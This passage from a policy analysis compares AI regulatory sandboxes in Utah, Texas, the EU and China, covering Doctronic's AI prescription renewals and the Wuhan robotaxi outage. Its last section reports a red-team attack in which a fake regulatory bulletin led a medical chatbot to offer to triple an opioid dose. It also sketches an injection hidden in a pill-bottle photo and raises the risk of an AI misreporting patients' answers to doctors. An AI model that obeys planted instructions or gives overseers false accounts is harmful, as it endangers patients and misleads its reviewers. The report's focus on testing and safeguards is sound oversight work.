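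This bargain gives a local government leverage that doesn't depend on its budget. Utah has only about 3.5 million people, so its agencies are small customers for an AI company. But when the startup Doctronic wanted its AI to renew prescriptions, no other state had allowed that, and the company had to accept Utah's terms. The leverage shrinks as more places offer the same relief, because companies can then choose the least demanding one.

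| | Utah | Texas | EU AI Act | Chinese robotaxi permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits the company? | The state's AI office and the agency that regulates the field | The Department of Information Resources | A national authority, or a regional or local scheme | The city government, within national rules |
| What does it gain? | The regulator won't enforce named state rules | A waiver of named state rules and licences | No fines under the Act if it follows guidance in good faith | Use of public roads without a driver |
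| What must it report? | Monthly data, complaints and harm to patients | Quarterly data on performance, risks and feedback | Whatever the agreed sandbox plan requires | Regular test reports and accidents |
| Who can halt the trial? | The AI office, at any time and for any reason | The department | The supervising authority | The city or the central government |
| Who pays for harm? | The company, under ordinary law | The company, under ordinary law | The company, under EU and national liability law | The operator, which must carry insurance |

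### Utah and Texas

Utah's legislature created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the state's Department of Commerce. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three objectives: to observe and learn, to protect the public and to foster innovation. The office can grant regulatory relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the field agrees, so a health company also has to persuade the division that licenses doctors.

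The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes several rounds of review, including an internal one and then one by outsiders with clinical, technical and public health experience. The company must also give the office a working copy of the product to attack, its insurance policy and, if the product includes generative AI, a list of the attacks the company has already tried. Few of the city purchases that Johnson and colleagues heard about involved anything as thorough.

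Texas opened its sandbox in January 2026 under its new AI law, according to the American Medical Association (2025). The Department of Information Resources may let a company test a system for up to 36 months without the state licences it would normally need. The attorney general cannot prosecute the company for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. The law's own bans still apply, including one on AI designed to incite self-harm.

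According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Arizona and Delaware are among the other states with sandbox frameworks, and Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasted one year and could be extended once, by up to another year. A short term is better for safety because the company has to come back with results.

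### The terms of the Doctronic trial

Doctronic runs a chatbot that answers health questions and connects users to doctors by video. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Utah that lets its AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The state announced the trial in January 2026. It published the signed text as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

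A patient proves their identity through an outside service, then uploads a photo of the pill bottle or old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances such as opioids, and it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

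In return, the licensing division agreed not to enforce the state's rules on unlicensed practice, or certain telehealth rules, against these renewals. It also agreed not to discipline the doctors named on them. Patients kept every right to sue. Doctronic must cover the state's losses from any claims, and it may not advertise its place in the programme without the office's approval. The advertising restriction is useful because a company could easily present a temporary exemption as a state endorsement.

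Doctors' review was to loosen in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

This is a sensible design, because the company must provide evidence to gain independence. However, the agreement lists the measures the company must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't specify how high any of them must be before the next phase begins. The EU's model clauses have the same gap, because their accuracy annex is blank. Utah's officials can refuse to let the trial proceed, but neither the company nor the public can tell beforehand what would make them refuse.

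The agreement also doesn't name the language model behind the product or require Doctronic to repeat a phase after changing the model. The company could complete the first two phases with one model and run the third with another, unless the office used its general power to impose further safeguards.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors still approved every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of the cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

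The AI would have renewed 72 of every 100 requests, and about two of those renewals would have lacked a doctor's support. It passed the other 28 to a doctor, who judged about nine of those referrals overly cautious. Most of the AI's errors were therefore on the safe side. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce needless referrals, but it would probably also produce more doubtful renewals, and the 97% figure would no longer describe the system in use.

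A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, or recorded an answer the patient never gave, both doctors could unknowingly approve a dangerous renewal. The state has since begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is reassuring about the AI's judgement, but it doesn't show that the AI collects accurate information from patients.

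The numbers are also too small to rule out rare harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no report of a serious safety incident, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase had such an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. Another 1,000 patients without an incident would lower that limit to 0.24%, which is still high for a service that might one day renew prescriptions for the whole state.

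The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Doctronic justifies the trial by arguing that people stop taking their medicines when renewal is a nuisance. Nobody can properly weigh the risk against the benefits until someone measures whether Utah's patients now take their medicines more regularly.

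### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed them. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued that a refill request is sometimes an important chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

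The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if it missed its safety benchmarks and reminded the board that its role was advisory.

The officials had the better argument about the first phase. Doctors were still checking renewals in advance, so suspending the trial then would have removed a service without making anyone much safer. The board's complaint matters more for the later phases, because its members have the most relevant expertise but had no vote on whether the trial should start and still have none on when doctors stop checking renewals in advance.

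The objections changed the trial. According to the state's slides, officials removed one drug from the list, tightened the rules on health records and had the company clarify liability in its terms for patients. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, has also set up a working group with the board. In May the office considered whether to make access to a patient's existing health record a condition of the trial, a question it analysed in its *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

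Meanwhile the programme grew. Under its second prescription agreement, with Legion, any patient who shows signs of suicidality or mania is sent straight to a clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It also approved three new trials that could end with AI providing care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). At the last public report before these approvals, Doctronic was still in its first phase. Utah was therefore extending the programme to harder decisions before it had seen an AI renew any prescription without a doctor's prior approval.

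Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argues that the FDA should set the rules, not a state commerce department. The FDA has more experience judging medical products. But as long as it stays out, the alternatives to Utah's conditions are a ban in every state or a market with no conditions, and each state can decide only for itself.

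### Europe's protection from fines

Article 57 of the AI Act requires each EU member state to set up at least one sandbox or join another country's. It also allows additional regional or local sandboxes, so a German state or a Spanish region could run its own alongside the national one. The authority supervising a sandbox can suspend a trial if it finds a significant risk that the company can't reduce.

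A company in a sandbox under the EU AI Act gets less than it would in Utah, and the rules still apply to it. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines but remain liable for damage to third parties. A participant can also use its sandbox records as evidence that its product complies with the Act.

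EU countries have been slow to open sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's research note for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a running sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had declared that they would, and 16 had not announced plans. In May 2026, still only one of the 27 member states had a running sandbox. The Digital Omnibus has since moved the deadline for opening one from August 2026 to August 2027. Nobody seems to have published a later count, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a regional or local sandbox operating under Article 57.

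Companies have little reason to hurry either. Most high-risk duties start only in December 2027, and until then a sandbox protects companies from fines that nobody can yet impose. Spain's sandbox, which opened in 2025 and took 12 high-risk systems, could offer its first participants little except advice. The Spanish supervisory agency used what it learned to publish guidelines for other companies in December 2025. These may be more useful than the trials because hundreds of companies can read them.

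A regional sandbox could be useful to a city that develops its own AI. The Commission's draft rules would admit only systems that are not yet on the market, which excludes most products a vendor would offer in a tender but not a model the city is still developing. Amsterdam's three-month trial of Smart Check, its welfare model, would have suited a sandbox well, because a supervisor could have seen the bias return when the city did.

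Cities that buy AI could benefit too. When a trial ends, the company can get a report on it from the authority, and a city could ask bidders for any such report. This would give the city independent evidence, which vendors' FactSheets almost never include.

Marcelin warns that companies may choose the least demanding sandbox, because national authorities will have different resources. Regional schemes would also make this problem worse, because regions competing for the same startups would be more tempted to be lenient.

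### China's zones and its driverless taxis

China has two national networks of AI zones. The science ministry started naming "innovation and development pilot zones" in 2019 and had approved 18 by the end of 2021. Nearly all are large cities, but one is Deqing, a county in Zhejiang province. The industry ministry has named 11 zones for applying AI in industry and services. Several cities, including Wuhan and Shenzhen, belong to both networks.

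Neither designation works like a Utah agreement. In its guidance, the science ministry asks zones to demonstrate uses of AI, try out policies and study AI's effects on society. A zone may decide which public data to open, which projects to fund and which streets or hospitals to offer for trials. It can't exempt a company from national law, and neither ministry attaches a standard set of safety conditions for companies. Governments and companies instead bargain over safety through permits for particular technologies. The most developed example is permits for driverless taxis, or robotaxis.

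China's national rules from 2021 let cities approve road tests by companies that insure each car for at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and report on the tests every six months. A transport ministry guide from December 2023 lets a fully driverless taxi carry passengers in a designated area with nobody from the company on board, if the city government consents and the company has at least one remote safety operator for every three cars.

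Cities have used this freedom in different ways. In Yizhuang, a development zone in south-east Beijing, officials moved the company's safety employee in stages from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back and finally to a remote control centre. Each stage depended on the company's record in the previous one, much like Utah's phases. A regulation that took effect in April 2025 gave the approach a legal basis across Beijing.

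Shenzhen has the clearest rule on who pays for harm. Its 2022 regulation makes the owner or manager of a driverless car liable when the car causes an accident with nobody driving. If a defect caused the accident, the owner can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out whether the sensors, the software or the mobile network failed. Shenzhen could write such a rule partly because it is a special economic zone, which gives it wider lawmaking powers than other cities.

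Wuhan has emphasised scale. In 2022 it became one of the first two Chinese cities to let Baidu, the search company, charge for rides in driverless cars. By mid-2024 Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had more than 400 cars there. FintecDaily's report on the restart in Wuhan (2026) puts the service area at 3,000 square kilometres.

### A hundred stopped cars

On the evening of 31 March 2026, people began calling Wuhan's traffic police about driverless taxis that had stopped in the middle of the road. Between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars had halted on ring roads and other main routes, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu* gives the figure as at least 100. Several drivers rear-ended the taxis, but police reported no injuries.

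The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping where they were. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before the police arrived. Another said the car had repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times, according to ifeng Tech's report on the return of service (2026). The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) also reported that emergency calls had failed in some cars. But a passenger quoted by FintecDaily got through in seconds and could open the door and walk away.

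An industry insider quoted in the same article thought the cars had probably done what their designers intended, and noted that Waymo's robotaxis had stopped in a similar way during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Stopping is reasonable for one car on a quiet street but dangerous for a hundred cars on fast roads at night, and these cars all stopped together because they all depended on the cloud. A regulator that tests cars one at a time would miss this fault.

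The remote operators couldn't solve the problem either, because the outage that disabled the cars also cut off the operators. The national minimum is one operator for every three cars, so a hundred stopped cars would have at least 34 operators, which might be enough if the connection worked. A city could test for this before granting a permit by cutting the connection to 20 cars at once on a closed road and timing how long each car takes to pull over and how long each passenger takes to reach a person.

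City police rescued passengers that night. Apollo Go confirmed the next day that it had suspended service across Wuhan, and on 2 April the city's transport bureau announced an investigation and promised to publish the findings. It is unclear whether the city ordered the suspension or the company chose it. China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had restored them by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go resumed service in three Wuhan districts, mostly away from the busy centre, in early August. The order of events suggests that the city was waiting for a signal from Beijing.

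By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed exactly what went wrong or how it had fixed it, so passengers in Wuhan were getting back into the cars without knowing whether the fault could recur.

Regulators seem to have learned from the failure in Wuhan. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require self-driving systems to handle a lost connection safely on their own instead of leaving the problem to remote staff. If the government adopts it, the failure in one pilot city will have led to a national rule. Wuhan's own permit evidently hadn't ensured this protection, although the city was well placed to ask for it.

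American cities often have less say than Wuhan. In California, state agencies issue permits for robotaxis. After a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the state's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits. City officials had opposed the service's expansion that summer but had no power to prevent it.

### Promotion or education?

Critics see these schemes mainly as a way to attract companies, and the evidence most often cited in favour of sandboxes does little to address that criticism. The Regulatory Review describes a major study of Britain's financial technology sandbox, which found that participants raised significantly more capital than similar firms outside it. This shows that investors like sandboxes, but not that customers were any safer.

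The institutions also have mixed motives. Utah's AI office is part of a commerce department and has a duty to foster innovation, though its officials say they have no interest in any particular company's success. Wuhan's government wants the city to be the centre of an industry, which may help explain why service resumed before anyone published the cause of the outage.

Defenders reply that regulators can't write good rules for technology they have never watched in use. Boyd made this case in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, where he described his department's core expertise as working out which professional boundaries to redraw. Utah law also requires his office to report each year to a legislative committee on the trials' findings and any laws it recommends.

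On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office and a state representative published a draft law on clinical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, AI that acts before a clinician has reviewed its output could operate only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls such a system, including its developer, would be liable for malpractice as a health provider is, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

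The draft defines human review particularly well. A clinician must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches them. Checking a sample doesn't count, nor does letting output go ahead unless somebody stops it, nor does review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. Human oversight usually becomes a formality in these ways, and a county buying a benefits agent could copy the definition into its contract today.

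By this standard, the second and third phases of Doctronic's trial would have no meaningful review. The draft would allow them only inside the sandbox, where the state can end them. It would also require hospitals to record the version of every AI tool in use, who may act on its output and whom to tell when it fails.

The education argument is therefore stronger than critics allow, at least for Utah and Spain, which both turned their trials into published guidance or draft rules. It is weaker for Wuhan, where the public learned of the fault because cars blocked the road. Openness seems to explain much of the difference. Utah published its contract, the early results and the board's letter, so outsiders could see that pass marks were missing. The Wuhan permits and the findings of the city's investigation have not had comparable scrutiny.

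### Has anyone tested alignment or agent security?

Utah has come closest on security. In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a security firm, gave Doctronic's chatbot a fake regulatory bulletin. The Next Web reports that the chatbot treated it as genuine and told them it would triple the standard dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid. Doctronic and the state replied that the researchers had tested the company's public chatbot.

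The trial's terms would have limited the damage anyway. OxyContin isn't on the drug list, and the AI isn't allowed to change a dose. The office also says the system has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. These are reliable if ordinary software, rather than the model, enforces them.

An outside team also attacked the trial system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", but typical users don't attack the system. It matters more what a determined person could obtain, perhaps by uploading a doctored photo of a pill bottle with an instruction for the AI in the small print. The check against Surescripts should catch an invented prescription, but it might miss an instruction to skip the questions about side effects.

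The agreement's security section doesn't address this kind of attack. It requires measures that would suit any online service, such as separate testing environments and software integrity checks. The state's review process is better than its contract here, because officials can attack the product themselves before signing. They could list the attacks that succeeded in the agreement and require the product to withstand them after every model change.

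None of the schemes appears to have tested alignment as such. In Spain and the rest of the EU, sandboxes check compliance with the AI Act, whose high-risk rules cover accuracy and resistance to attack but do not separately require an AI to report honestly on its own work. The Chinese permits are for driving.

Utah could add an alignment test to the Doctronic trial without much trouble. The company has promised to log every decision point and already sends the office excerpts from a random sample of cases each month. The office could ask for full transcripts of 300 renewals and compare what each patient wrote with what the AI told the reviewing doctor. It could also disconnect a test copy of the AI from Surescripts and count the false reports, as a county could with its income database. These tests would check whether the AI gave doctors a true account of the patient, which the doctors' 97%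 figure can't measure.
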